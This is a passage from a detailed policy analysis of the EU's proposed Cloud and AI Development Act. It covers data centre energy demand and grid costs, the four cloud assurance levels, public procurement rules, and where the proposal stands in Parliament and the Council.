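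The increase is large partly because the starting point, 119.4 TWh, is about 70% higher than the IEA's estimate for 2024. With a PUE of 1.3, the Commission's 12.4 GW would use 119.4 TWh a year only if average utilisation were about 85%. The increase also depends on multiplying by three, which assumes that the new data centres run as intensively as the old ones and are no more efficient. With the IEA's starting point, the same method gives an increase of about 140 TWh.

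The report also attributes too much of the growth to the Commission's plan. If capacity grew by 12% a year, as the Commission expects without CADA, it would reach about 27 GW in 2032, which is 60% of the way from today's capacity to the target. Pausing CADA would not reduce that part of the growth, but pausing the very large projects would.

Beyond Fossil Fuels puts the extra grid and fuel costs at €73.45 billion. The Spanish outlet El Folio gives a breakdown for 2027 to 2032 that adds up to slightly more, with €28.8 billion for grids and €44.76 billion for gas. El Folio points out that this is an estimate based on the report's assumptions and that nobody has approved it as public spending. The 2027 to 2032 period begins two years before the Commission expects the law to enter into force.

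How much the total would affect household bills depends on who pays it. Data centre operators buy their own electricity, so they would pay for much of the gas. Grid costs are more likely to reach other customers, because grid operators recover them through charges on everyone who uses the network. Even if all €73.56 billion were spread evenly over all the electricity the EU uses, it would add about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay some €16 more.

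That calculation leaves out the effect on wholesale prices, which could be larger. In each hour, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand normally sets the price for all electricity sold on the EU's wholesale market. If gas plants are needed in more hours because of data centres, everyone buying at the market price pays more, including people whose supply comes from wind or nuclear power. The increase would be greatest in countries where new generation lags behind demand.

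Beyond Fossil Fuels calculates that data centres would add 205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if half of the new capacity ran on gas. This must be a total for several years. Half of the extra demand is 119 TWh a year, so 205 million tonnes in a single year would mean 1.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about four times what a modern gas plant emits. The EU caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry, so some of the extra emissions would force cuts elsewhere and raise the carbon price.

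Gas also matters for the Committee's warning about dependence. Beyond Fossil Fuels expects the EU to import an additional 27.27 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas, including 16.7 million from the United States. A European cloud company could keep its customers' data beyond the reach of American courts and still rely on American gas to power its servers.

Executive Digest's *Expansão dos centros de dados na UE pode afetar segurança energética* (2026) reports that the campaigners also warn the expansion could hold back the electrification of industry. A steelmaker that wants to replace a coal furnace with an electric one needs a large grid connection, often in the same industrial areas that suit data centres. A single large data centre can use up the spare capacity of a local substation, so this concern applies whether the extra demand is 140 TWh or 239 TWh.

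### The Commission's answer: grids, flexibility and contracts

The Commission relies heavily on other legislation for the electricity supply. Its European Grids Package is meant to prepare the networks for future demand through better planning, faster permits and guidance on connections. Countries could also change how they manage the queue for grid connections. Many grid operators serve applicants in the order they apply, so a speculative project can hold up one that is ready to build. The Commission suggests considering how ready a project is and whether it would help the grid.

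A better queue can help a lot where speculative applications are the problem, but it doesn't add capacity. If a substation has room for 100 MW and three serious developers each want 100 MW, two will still have to wait.

Flexible connections can make more use of existing lines. Suppose the local grid can supply a 100 MW data centre for all but 200 hours of the year, when only 60 MW is available. With an ordinary connection agreement, the developer might wait years for a new line. The data centre could open now if the developer accepted a flexible agreement to cut demand by 40 MW in those hours. This would reduce the electricity available to it by 8,000 megawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what it could otherwise use.

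Companies can pause some computing, such as training an AI model, for an evening or move it to another country, but a hospital needs its patient records immediately. Batteries can cover a short gap in the power supply and diesel generators a longer one, though the generators pollute the air for people living nearby. The proposal directs governments to facilitate flexible agreements but does not require data centres to accept them.

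Tripling data centre capacity would add about 23 GW of average demand, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, assuming a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 and 70% utilisation. Most of that demand would remain at peak hours, such as winter evenings, unless data centres had agreed to cut back. Flexibility is most valuable at those hours, so the agreements need to specify how much an operator must reduce its demand, for how long and how often.

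The Commission also wants governments to remove barriers to power purchase agreements, long-term contracts in which a customer buys electricity directly from a producer. A data centre operator that promises to buy a wind farm's output for ten or fifteen years helps the developer borrow the money to build it. The operator gets a predictable price in return.

Such a contract adds to the electricity supply only if it leads somebody to build a wind farm that they would not have built otherwise. If the wind farm is already running, the data centre gets the clean electricity on paper, and other customers use more electricity from other sources. A new wind farm may generate as much electricity over a year as the data centre uses, but produce nothing on a windless night. The contract then adds to annual generation, but the grid operator still has to find a way to meet peak demand.

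Projects have a further incentive to help keep the grid stable, because doing so counts towards strategic project status. But a project could qualify on other criteria without helping the grid.

### Efficiency rules and the voluntary agreement

In September 2026 the Commission separately proposed a common rating scheme for individual data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. The Brussels Times reports that it would cover energy and water use, the reuse of waste heat, on-site clean generation and the ability to adjust demand when the grid is under strain. The scheme is a delegated regulation, which is binding and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027.

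A label informs customers and investors but does not limit how much electricity a data centre may use. Minimum performance standards could exclude the least efficient designs. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) invites comments on such standards until 14 December 2026, so their content is still undecided.

The Commission is also preparing an agreement to speed up the expansion of data centres. A leaked draft would make it voluntary and not force companies to accept new green commitments, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). The agreement therefore does little to address the Committee's question about electricity, because the companies with the least efficient plans can decline to sign. It doesn't make the rating scheme voluntary or settle what the minimum standards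 will require.

Even strict efficiency rules could offset only a small part of the growth. Lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 across 37.2 GW of data centres, at 70% utilisation, would save about 23 TWh a year, while the expansion would add 198 TWh. Even if cooling and other overheads used no electricity, the computers alone would use 228 TWh, more than twice what data centres use in total today.

More efficient chips would not necessarily help either, because the EU has set its target as electrical capacity. If chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity, a 100 MW data centre can do twice as much computing, but it can still draw 100 MW. Europe would save electricity only if it decided that it needed fewer megawatts. A target for useful computing would reward efficiency better, but it would be harder to define because chips suited to AI may be poor at other work.

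Reusing waste heat from data centres could replace gas boilers in nearby homes, provided the area has a district heating network or can afford to build one. The Brussels Times reports that about half of the waste heat from European data centres could meet the heating needs of around 4 million households. Reusing the heat wouldn't reduce the electricity that data centres take from the grid.

### Where the grid already sets limits

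Ireland is the clearest example of data centres growing faster than the power system. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. That growth led the grid operator to freeze new data centres in Dublin.

The EU as a whole is a long way from that. Even with tripled capacity and 70% utilisation, data centres would use about 10% of its electricity, less than half the Irish share. But data centres depend on local grids, so if developers keep building around Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris, those areas could face Dublin's problem while Europe as a whole has electricity to spare. This is the best argument for acceleration zones, because a government can put them where the grid has room.

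In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator set conditions for connecting new data centres. To deal with peak hours, the centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity they request. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their annual use with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. Spain has also set a minimum renewable share of 80% for large new data centres, El Folio reports.

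The Irish approach protects other customers better than anything in CADA. But generation that can run at any hour often means gas turbines, which add to emissions even if the data centre buys enough wind power over the year to meet the 80% rule. Batteries are cleaner but can't power a large data centre through several windless days at a reasonable price.

Such rules could also widen the gap between American and European cloud companies. Amazon or Microsoft can finance a wind farm, a battery and a gas plant for a single site. A regional cloud company planning a 3 MW building would struggle to, and few developers would sign a fifteen-year power contract with a small customer that might not last that long. The proposal tells governments to consider on-site storage and clean generation when they choose a zone. If a government arranged these for the whole zone and let every data centre pay for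 its share, smaller European firms could meet the same conditions without building their own power supply.

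## Public purchasing and the four assurance levels

The proposal tries to reduce dependence on foreign providers mainly by requiring public bodies to buy cloud services that have a Union assurance level. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this requirement as probably the most consequential part of the law. But only the top two of the four levels exclude most foreign-controlled providers, and the Commission expects about 10% of public-sector uses to need one of those two.

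Critics object to the levels for opposite reasons. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the European think tank Open Future, that the rules are likely to preserve the status quo. CCIA Europe, an association of large technology companies, complains in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that the rules would shut trusted foreign firms out of parts of the market.

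### What each level requires

A provider counts as foreign-controlled if a government or company outside the EU can exercise decisive influence over it, directly or through other companies. A German subsidiary of Amazon is therefore foreign-controlled. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set these main criteria:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
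|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, servers and customer data in the EU | Also staff and subcontractors | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Technical support | Can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from inside the EU | Only from EU residents inside the EU | As level 3 |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
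| Foreign software | No specific rule | Allowed with code audits and an exit plan | As level 2 | Allowed only if no foreign party controls its development |
| Foreign-controlled provider | Can qualify | Can qualify with safeguards | Only from an approved country | Cannot qualify |

Level 1 is mostly about location, so Amazon could meet it with a European subsidiary and European data centres while remaining subject to American law. The only condition on foreign control is that the provider's home country must not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government could use that knowledge for spying. China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese providers would probably fail even level 1.

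At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot restrict the service and that no foreign party can access customer data, interrupt the service or degrade it. It must also show that its owner cannot force it to apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. As written, these requirements cover the Commission's two worries about dependence, which are foreign access to data and foreign shutdowns.

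The software rule at level 4 could be hard even for European companies to meet. Many build their services on American operating systems or management software, and they would have to show that no foreign company decides how those products develop.

The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips. Warso and Irion criticise this because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. The gap matters more over several years than in a sudden shutdown. Servers already in a European data centre would normally keep running, but the provider will eventually need replacements, and a foreign government can block their export.

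### Whether American providers could pass level 2

The two groups of critics disagree most about the effect of the rules at level 2. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thinks the global hyperscalers' existing services are likely to meet the first two levels. Several hyperscalers sell "sovereign" versions of their services in Europe, with local staff and separate systems. Warso and Irion also expect level 2 to allow such arrangements.

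In the preamble to the proposal, the European Commission argues that providers' tailored versions do not deal with the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption. If that is true, they seem unlikely to pass at level 2, where the provider has to prevent both.

The list of evidence for auditors is strict too. A foreign-controlled provider should show that it is unable to comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data. Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate suggests this would be difficult. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds might satisfy the technical part, but most software has to decrypt data to process it. An auditor who took the wording literally might fail every American provider, while a more lenient one could accept a separate subsidiary, a good contract and a promise to fight requests in court.

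The evidence list is only indicative, so auditors would have a lot of discretion until the Commission adopted more detailed rules.

### How a service earns its level

The procedure has five steps:

1. For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. For levels 2 to 4, it pays an independent organisation for an audit.
2. The provider applies to the national authority in the EU country where it has its head office or registered office. Small and medium-sized companies can skip this at level 1, because their own statement counts automatically throughout the EU.
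3. The authority has 60 days to examine the evidence. It can stop the clock, normally for up to 30 days, while it waits for more information.
4. If it intends to approve the service, the other member states have 60 days to object. If none does, the recognition applies throughout the EU and the service goes into a public register.
5. If an objecting country and the first authority cannot agree, the country can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

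EU-wide recognition would let a French provider that has passed the audit sell to Polish or Portuguese ministries without going through another national scheme. American firms with European subsidiaries would benefit just as much at the assurance levels they can reach.

The provider chooses and pays its auditor, which is a familiar weakness of audits. To limit the conflict of interest, the proposal says that the fee cannot depend on the result and that the auditor cannot provide related non-audit services to the provider in the 12 months before or after the audit. The auditor also must not have audited the provider under these rules in the previous ten years. This last condition is hard to reconcile with the annual review of each audit, which the same auditor is allowed to carry out.

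To assess control, the auditor traces ownership up to the final owners and looks at everyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes. Vetoes, loans and long supply contracts also count if they give someone similar power. A provider with only European shareholders could therefore fail level 3 if it depended on one American company's money.

Providers must report any change that could affect their assurance level. Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity would have put the Dutch company under foreign control. Solvinity could then have kept level 1 or possibly level 2. It could have kept level 3 only if the Commission had approved the United States, and it could not have kept level 4. The levels wouldn't stop such a purchase, but public customers would learn that their supplier no longer met the requirement.

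CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a statement from an association of cloud providers, praises the definitions from level 3 upwards but warns that subcontractors could be used to get round them. The annex leaves room for this because its rules on subcontractors at levels 3 and 4 cover only those that have a direct contract with the provider and may need classified or sensitive information. An American company that owns the building and supplies the power might not need any such information, but it could still cut the power.

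### The level 3 route for approved third countries

Under Article 18, the Commission could open level 3 to providers from particular countries. A country would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has decided that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot make the provider interrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
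- It does not block the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its own cloud market open to EU providers.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

In addition to approval of the country, the provider would need the same kinds of safeguards as at level 2 and would have to pass the audit.

The United States would struggle to meet several of the conditions under its current law. American courts can order providers to hand over data, and the government uses sanctions widely and restricts exports of advanced chips. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom look like more plausible candidates. The Commission discussed its options with all three while preparing the proposal, and the EU has already accepted their data protection rules.

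CCIA Europe calls the standard impossible and says that no major technology-producing country meets it, including the EU. The sanctions condition partly supports this claim, because the EU also makes companies apply its sanctions. But a country could still pass if the EU accepts its sanctions, so the condition is demanding but not obviously impossible. CCIA Europe would make a better case by testing Japan or the United Kingdom against the six conditions and showing which ones it fails.

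The last two conditions are ordinary trade policy. They give other countries a reason to open their markets but don't make European data safer, which supports the charge that the rules are partly protectionist.

Warso and Irion have the opposite worry, that the Commission might approve a country too easily once the law is in force. The Commission would need the backing of a committee of national representatives, but Parliament would not vote. The Commission also would not have to explain its decision, since Article 18 requires it to publish only a list of countries. Warso and Irion recommend a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. These safeguards would take little effort, and they would also help a foreign government understand why the Commission had turned it down.

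### How a hospital authority would buy

Suppose a public authority runs three hospitals. It keeps patient records with an American cloud provider and also rents cloud software for its website and staff training.

The national government would carry out the risk assessment under Article 29, within a year of the law's entry into force and then at least every two years. Health is one of the sectors covered, but the government would also have to decide that keeping the records contributes to the "preservation of public order", a term the proposal does not define. It would consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign government obtained them or the service stopped. A hospital that cannot see its patients' allergies and medication is in serious trouble within hours, so most governments would probably include the records.

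The government then chooses level 2, 3 or 4. It reports the result to the Commission within three months, and the Commission can set a different level if it finds the choice inappropriate.

If the government chooses level 3, Article 30 allows the authority to buy only services with level 2, 3 or 4. The article does not say that the service must have the level the government chose, although the preamble makes that intention fairly clear. Parliament and the Council should fix the wording, because an authority could otherwise try to buy a level 2 service.

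It is also unclear whether the website and training software need the higher level. Article 30 applies to authorities "whose activities" the government has identified, which could cover everything such an authority buys. *Cloud and AI regulation must be built on capability*, a position paper from the Swedish internet infrastructure organisation Netnod, argues that the requirements should apply to the critical function, not automatically to the whole organisation. That would be a sensible change, because there is little benefit in requiring that only EU citizens maintain the server that hosts the visiting hours.

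The authority looks in the public register, invites bids from level 3 providers and considers whether to use more than one. If the risk assessment requires a move to another service, Article 29(6) allows at most 12 months but doesn't specify when they begin. So some authorities would have to move existing services, contrary to the impact assessment. In those 12 months, the hospitals might have to run the tender, copy the records, test the new system and train the staff while treating patients.

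There are three exceptions, which an authority may use only in justified cases:

- **Missing alternatives.** The register has no service that can do the job, and no adequate alternative exists. The authority must not have caused this by writing an artificially narrow tender.
- **A failed tender.** The authority tried a similar purchase within the previous year and got no suitable bids or bidders.
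- **Disproportionate cost.** Following the rules would force it to pay far too much.

The third exception could exempt many purchases from the rule, because the proposal sets no threshold for disproportionate cost. A level 3 service might cost the hospitals 20% more, plus the cost of moving, and authorities would disagree about whether the added security justified the expense. CISPE says the procurement rules underestimate the power of convenience, and an authority that wants to stay with its present supplier could use this exception to do so. Article 24 penalises providers that break the rules, but the proposal contains no penalties for public buyers that misuse an exception.

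The exceptions also refer to purchases, not to the 12-month deadline. A hospital authority that found no suitable service could buy a service that lacks the required assurance level, but it might still breach the duty to migrate.

If the government had decided that the records did not concern public order, the authority would need only a level 1 service. Its American provider could write a statement of conformity, get it recognised, and keep the contract.

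Governments have until one year after the law enters into force to name the authorities that recognise services, and the law starts to apply on the same day. Recognition can then take four months or more. Unless governments act early, public bodies may at first find little in the register except level 1 services from small companies.

### How much business the levels could move

The Commission assumes that 70% of public-sector uses fall into level 1, 20% into level 2, 9% into level 3 and 1% into level 4. This split is uncertain, but it is enough for a rough calculation. Suppose spending follows the same split, and European providers win 15% of the business wherever American firms can compete, in line with their current market share.

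| Levels closed to American providers | European share of public-sector spending |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 23.5% |
| Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 40.5% |

The second row follows from the text of the proposal, while the third would require auditors to fail every American provider at level 2. The 17-percentage-point difference between the two rows is worth more to European providers than levels 3 and 4 together. The table probably overstates the gain from levels 3 and 4 somewhat, because European providers likely do some of the most sensitive work already. But sensitive systems may cost more to run, so these levels could account for more than 10% of spending.

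If public bodies made up a fifth of the market, closing levels 3 and 4 would raise the European share of the whole market from 15% to 16.7%, and closing level 2 as well would raise it to 20.1%. To reach the Commission's goal of 30%, European providers would need many private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements, as the Commission hopes they will.

### Points for European added value

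At the lower levels, European firms would have to rely on the award criteria. Article 32 requires public buyers to give points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. Buyers assess how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, uses technology developed in the EU, innovates in ways that make supply more secure, and runs the service on European hardware where feasible. According to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Eubelius, the duty applies whatever the value of the contract.

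These criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", which is close to the opposite of what the Committee wants. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%.

A weight of 12.5% could still change the result. In the earlier invented contest, the American bid led by 90 to 80 on price and quality, but with this weight the European bid wins by 82.5 points to 78.75. Full marks for added value can then overcome a lead of about 14 points on everything else.

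The wording is also odd. In that example, the added value score decided the contest, so the losing bidder could argue that the buyer had broken the rule. But any criterion with some weight can decide a close contest, and a criterion that never could would have no purpose. The Commission presumably means that added value should not outweigh price and quality, and stating a maximum weight would make the article clearer.

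American bidders would not always score zero either, because none of the four criteria depends on who owns the company. Suppose the American firm in the example uses some European software and has a research laboratory in Munich that developed part of the service. If that earned it 50 points for added value instead of 0, it would win by 85 to 82.5. The work in Munich would benefit Europe, but the customer would still have a provider subject to American law.

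The duty also applies only to "innovative" cloud services and AI systems, and the proposal does not define the word. A ministry renewing its email and file storage could reasonably say that the purchase is not innovative. Such purchases probably make up a large part of public cloud spending.

### The 25% objective for small firms

Under Article 33, the objective is for 25% of all of a country's procurement of cloud services and AI systems to go to innovative SMEs. The preamble describes a much smaller objective, 25% of the relevant innovation procedures. If a country spends €1 billion a year on cloud and AI, and €100 million of that goes through innovation procedures, the objective is €250 million under the article and could be €25 million under the preamble.

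The SMEs do not have to be European. A small European firm could also win a contract and spend most of the money on Microsoft services that it adapts for the customer. It would again be unclear whether such a firm counts as innovative, because nobody has defined the term.

Governments would have to explain in their national strategies how they plan to reach 25%, and report every year on the number and value of contracts SMEs won. The reports would leave out who owns the winning firms, so they couldn't show whether the money was reducing dependence.

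Articles 32 and 33 fall well short of the Committee's demand that procurement support European providers. They would give European firms an advantage in some tenders and make governments consider small suppliers more carefully, but they would not direct any fixed share of spending to European companies. Before the Commission published its proposal, DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology firms, had asked it to include an explicit European preference and to make interoperability (the ability to work with other providers' systems) a condition for market access, but Article 32 does neither.

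The Commission has a legal reason to be cautious, because the EU has signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which restricts discrimination against bidders from other signatories, including the United States. The Commission relies in the Act's preamble on the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public order. That exception makes levels 2 to 4 easier to defend than a general preference for European companies. If the Committee wants a heavily weighted criterion, it needs to explain how the criterion would fit with the agreement or accept the risk of a trade dispute.

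### The case that little would change

Warso and Irion give two main reasons for expecting the status quo to continue, besides the openings at levels 2 and 3.

The first is the public order threshold. Activities below it get level 1 without an assessment against the risk criteria in Article 29, and Warso and Irion put these at about 70% of public-sector activities. A city's school admissions system might hold sensitive information about thousands of children, but a government could decide that its failure would not threaten public order. Warso and Irion recommend removing the threshold or at least defining it broadly. Removing it would make the restrictions harder to defend under trade rules, because that defence relies on the public order exception. A broad definition looks safer, but a trade tribunal might not accept one that covered almost everything.

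Their second reason is that level 1 could become a ceiling. If the city wanted to require level 3 for school admissions, it might not be allowed to. Under Article 30, bodies outside the public order category "shall use" level 1 services, and the article doesn't specify whether they may require more. Irion also wrote a separate position paper with four colleagues, reported in the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), where she says that the proposal "could even prevent" public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative.

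That is possible, but the text is less clear than her warning suggests. The explanatory memorandum describes level 1 as a "minimum requirement", and a level 3 service meets all the level 1 criteria. The city could choose a European provider that made the best bid, but it might not be able to exclude the others in advance. Adding "at least" before "level 1" would settle much of this, and lawmakers who say the levels are meant as minimums should have no reason to refuse.

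Warso and Irion also find a gap in the rules on AI training. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI on data "generated by using" the service. That clearly covers the record of which doctor opened which file, but less clearly the file itself. The rule also doesn't expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on customer data inside the EU. The list of evidence for auditors is better, since it includes contracts that limit the use of data to delivering the service, but it is only indicative. Warso and Irion's proposal to require the public body's explicit permission would therefore protect patients more reliably.

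Another concern is the Commission's power. It could overrule a government's choice of level, settle disputes between national authorities, approve third countries and amend the criteria, which it would review at least every 18 months. Warso and Irion fear that the Commission would be exposed to geopolitical pressure, and they would instead give the coordinating role to an independent board of national authorities. Such a board might resist US pressure better than the Commission could during a trade negotiation, but it might also take longer to reach decisions.

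The claim that the status quo would continue would need evidence that American providers can pass a level 2 audit, and that the 70% of activities at level 1 also account for most of the spending. The argument about the design of the rules is strong, but nobody has audited a service under them yet. If auditors applied level 2 strictly, the public sector would change a good deal.

### The case that the rules discriminate

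CCIA Europe is right that levels 3 and 4 treat providers differently according to who controls them. An American company could have better security than every European rival and still not qualify. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes this as a shift from assessing how services operate to assessing who controls them.

The association goes too far when it says no international provider could satisfy the framework. Foreign-controlled providers can qualify at levels 1 and 2, which by the Commission's estimate cover 90% of uses.

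CCIA Europe wants to replace the rules on origin with technical security criteria that an auditor can verify. For this to work, CCIA Europe would have to show that technical measures can protect a customer from a legal order. Encryption, for example, would not help a hospital whose cloud provider was ordered to suspend its account.

A more promising idea, from Netnod, is to have operators prove through practical failure drills that they could keep going without a supplier. A hospital might disconnect its main cloud service one Sunday morning and see whether doctors could open the records on a second system within an hour. The drill would test whether the hospital could keep working through a shutdown, whoever owned the provider, and would also be useful preparation for an ordinary outage. It would not address the risk of foreign access to data, so the most sensitive uses would still need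 something like levels 3 and 4.

CCIA Europe predicts fragmentation, with discrimination "in 27 different ways". The criteria for each level would be the same everywhere, but governments would carry out the risk assessments, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports. If France required level 3 for patient records and Ireland required level 2, an American provider could sell to Irish hospitals but not to French hospitals. Some of this variation is reasonable, since countries face different risks. The Commission could reduce it through the common assessment method and its power to change a government's choice.

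The proposal should be compared with the present situation, in which some countries have their own rules for sovereign cloud services and others are preparing them. CCIA Europe would need to show that 27 risk assessments based on one set of criteria would divide the market more than separate national schemes do, which seems unlikely. *Cloud AI Development Act*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, welcomes the proposal's single framework and asks for objective, verifiable criteria and openness to trusted partners.

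CCIA Europe has a stronger point about private companies. Article 31 lets private operators in critical sectors assess their cloud services in a similar way. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) lists energy, transport, banking and healthcare among these sectors. But the Commission could later use a delegated act to make the assessments compulsory and specify what companies must do about the risks. Parliament or the Council could block such an act within two months, or five if either asked for more time, but they could not amend it. As CCIA Europe says, a rule that might make banks and power companies across Europe change their cloud providers should go through a full legislative procedure.

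## What Parliament and the Council have done with the proposal

Parliament has only just started to amend CADA. A draft of its changes became available in late November 2026, and there was no sign of an agreed Council position by early December. So far no confirmed amendment matches any of the Committee's requests, although the draft may contain some that do.

### How an advisory opinion can change a law

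The Committee can't propose amendments itself. A member of Parliament or a national government has to take up its idea, and Parliament and the Council then have to agree on the same wording. CADA follows the ordinary legislative procedure, which puts the two on an equal footing, as Parliament's summary of the proposal notes. The usual stages are these:

1. One or more of Parliament's specialist committees take charge of the proposal. A member called the rapporteur writes a draft report, which consists mainly of amendments to the Commission's text. The other political groups each choose a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them.
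2. Other members of the committee add their own amendments. The rapporteur and the shadows try to merge these into compromises, and the committee votes. Its version becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate unless the full Parliament steps in.
3. Meanwhile, national officials go through the proposal in a Council working party, and ministers agree the Council's own version. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, have to support it.
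4. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council meet, with the Commission present, and work out a single text.
5. Parliament and the Council each vote on that text. If either rejects it, further rounds follow.

The Commission keeps some influence after handing over its proposal, because the Council normally needs unanimity to adopt a change that the Commission opposes.

An idea from the Committee's opinion could enter the text at any of the first four stages. The opinion came out about two months before Parliament's draft, early enough for the drafters to have read it. That doesn't prove they used it, since other organisations want similar changes and some asked for them first. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Parliament's second-largest group, called for European ownership criteria just before the Commission published its proposal, almost four months before the Committee's warning, according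 to Agence Europe's *S&D group in European Parliament wants European ownership criteria*. The Committee will therefore have a weak claim to any ownership rule that ends up in the law. An amendment whose written justification cites the opinion would be much better evidence of the Committee's influence.

The Commission also publishes replies to the main recommendations in the Committee's opinions. A reply can be useful even if Parliament and the Council ignore the opinion, since the Commission could, for example, promise to study Europe's electricity generation. Replies tend to come some months after the opinion, so there may not be one on CADA yet.

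### Where the procedure stands

The file, numbered 2026/0138(COD), is at its first reading, and Parliament's work is still at the committee stage.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The Commission sends the proposal to Parliament and the Council |
| July 2026 | The S&D group chooses its shadow rapporteur |
| Late September 2026 | The EESC most likely adopts its opinion |
| 11 November 2026 | Members of Parliament set out what they want from the law |
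| By 24 November 2026 | The rapporteurs' draft report is available |
| No confirmed date | Committee vote, Parliament's mandate and the Council's position |
| End of 2027 | The Commission's forecast for the end of negotiations |
| Early 2029 | The Commission's forecast for the law's entry into force |

The Spanish edition of Euronews announced on 11 November that Parliament was presenting a report (*La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). But on 24 November the German technology news site heise online wrote that the draft was now available, several days late (*Cloud- und KI-Gesetz*, 2026). The most likely explanation for the gap is that members described their plans before the text was ready.

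The notice refers to rapporteurs in the plural, which suggests that two committees may share responsibility for the proposal. This can slow a law down, because a compromise needs a majority in both committees, but it also makes the full Parliament less likely to reopen the compromise.

Committee members can still delete anything in a draft report, and they often table hundreds of amendments to a law of this size, so a committee vote before spring 2027 would be quick.

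The Council's public record begins with the proposal, which the Council Secretariat sent to national delegations on 4 June. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency chairs the talks and writes the compromise texts. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of December 2026, followed by Lithuania and then, from July 2027, Greece. If the Commission's forecast is right, Lithuania and Greece will lead most of the negotiations with Parliament.

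The Commission proposed CADA together with the Chips Act 2.0, a law on semiconductors, and Parliament's summary says that the two need to be read together. Members who worry that a European cloud would still run on American chips could try to amend either one. Some may prefer the Chips Act, since CADA's assurance levels don't cover hardware.

### What members of Parliament want

In November, the members said they wanted CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and to help its own technology industry grow and compete worldwide, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The Committee and the Commission would both agree with these broad aims, but the aims don't settle whether a public buyer should prefer a European company, or by how much.

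Before the Commission made its proposal, a large majority in Parliament, made up of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Greens, passed a resolution on technological sovereignty. heise online's *Digital liberation* describes it as a demand for more European AI, more open-source software and independence from American infrastructure. The resolution also called for an ambitious Cloud and AI Development Act.

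Those four groups could pass almost any amendment they agreed on. But a resolution isn't binding, and members can easily vote for independence in general while disagreeing about who should pay for it. A member who wants to exclude American companies from public contracts and one who only wants more European start-ups could both have voted for the resolution.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted by EPRS, defines the goal of digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". Supporters of ownership rules can cite the reference to independence, and opponents the reference to openness.

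The S&D group has the clearest public position. In its roadmap, the group said that a registered office in the EU and European ownership "should be essential criteria" in supporting cloud and AI capacity. Its negotiator on CADA is Nicola Zingaretti, who leads the Italian Democratic Party's members in Parliament. *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (Magenta, 2026) reported his appointment in July, though he is a shadow rapporteur, despite the headline. Zingaretti promised to work for technological autonomy and competitiveness but didn't repeat the demand on ownership. He may expect to retreat from that demand, as the S&D group holds fewer than a fifth of the seats.

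The EPP is the largest group in Parliament, so its view matters most for any amendment. It organised a hearing on CADA and the Chips Act 2.0. The EPP Group's *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future* lists members of Parliament, EU institutions and industry as participants. The announcement mentions both sovereignty and competitiveness, but not which the group would choose if a European service cost more.

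### Who is pushing for changes, and who wants no law

According to the EPRS briefing updated on 18 November, several EU organisations support the proposal. The critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. This division is roughly what one would expect from the companies' interests, but the supporters also disagree among themselves.

Connect Europe, the telecom association, published its requests in November, when members of Parliament were preparing their amendments. It wants faster procedures outside the acceleration zones too, to avoid a "two-speed deployment framework". Under its proposal, governments would consider a project's value for Europe's resilience and technological sovereignty and whether it meets sustainability requirements. The Committee wants more conditions attached to the zones. A member could support both requests, but would then have to decide whether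 projects outside the zones also need a social and environmental assessment.

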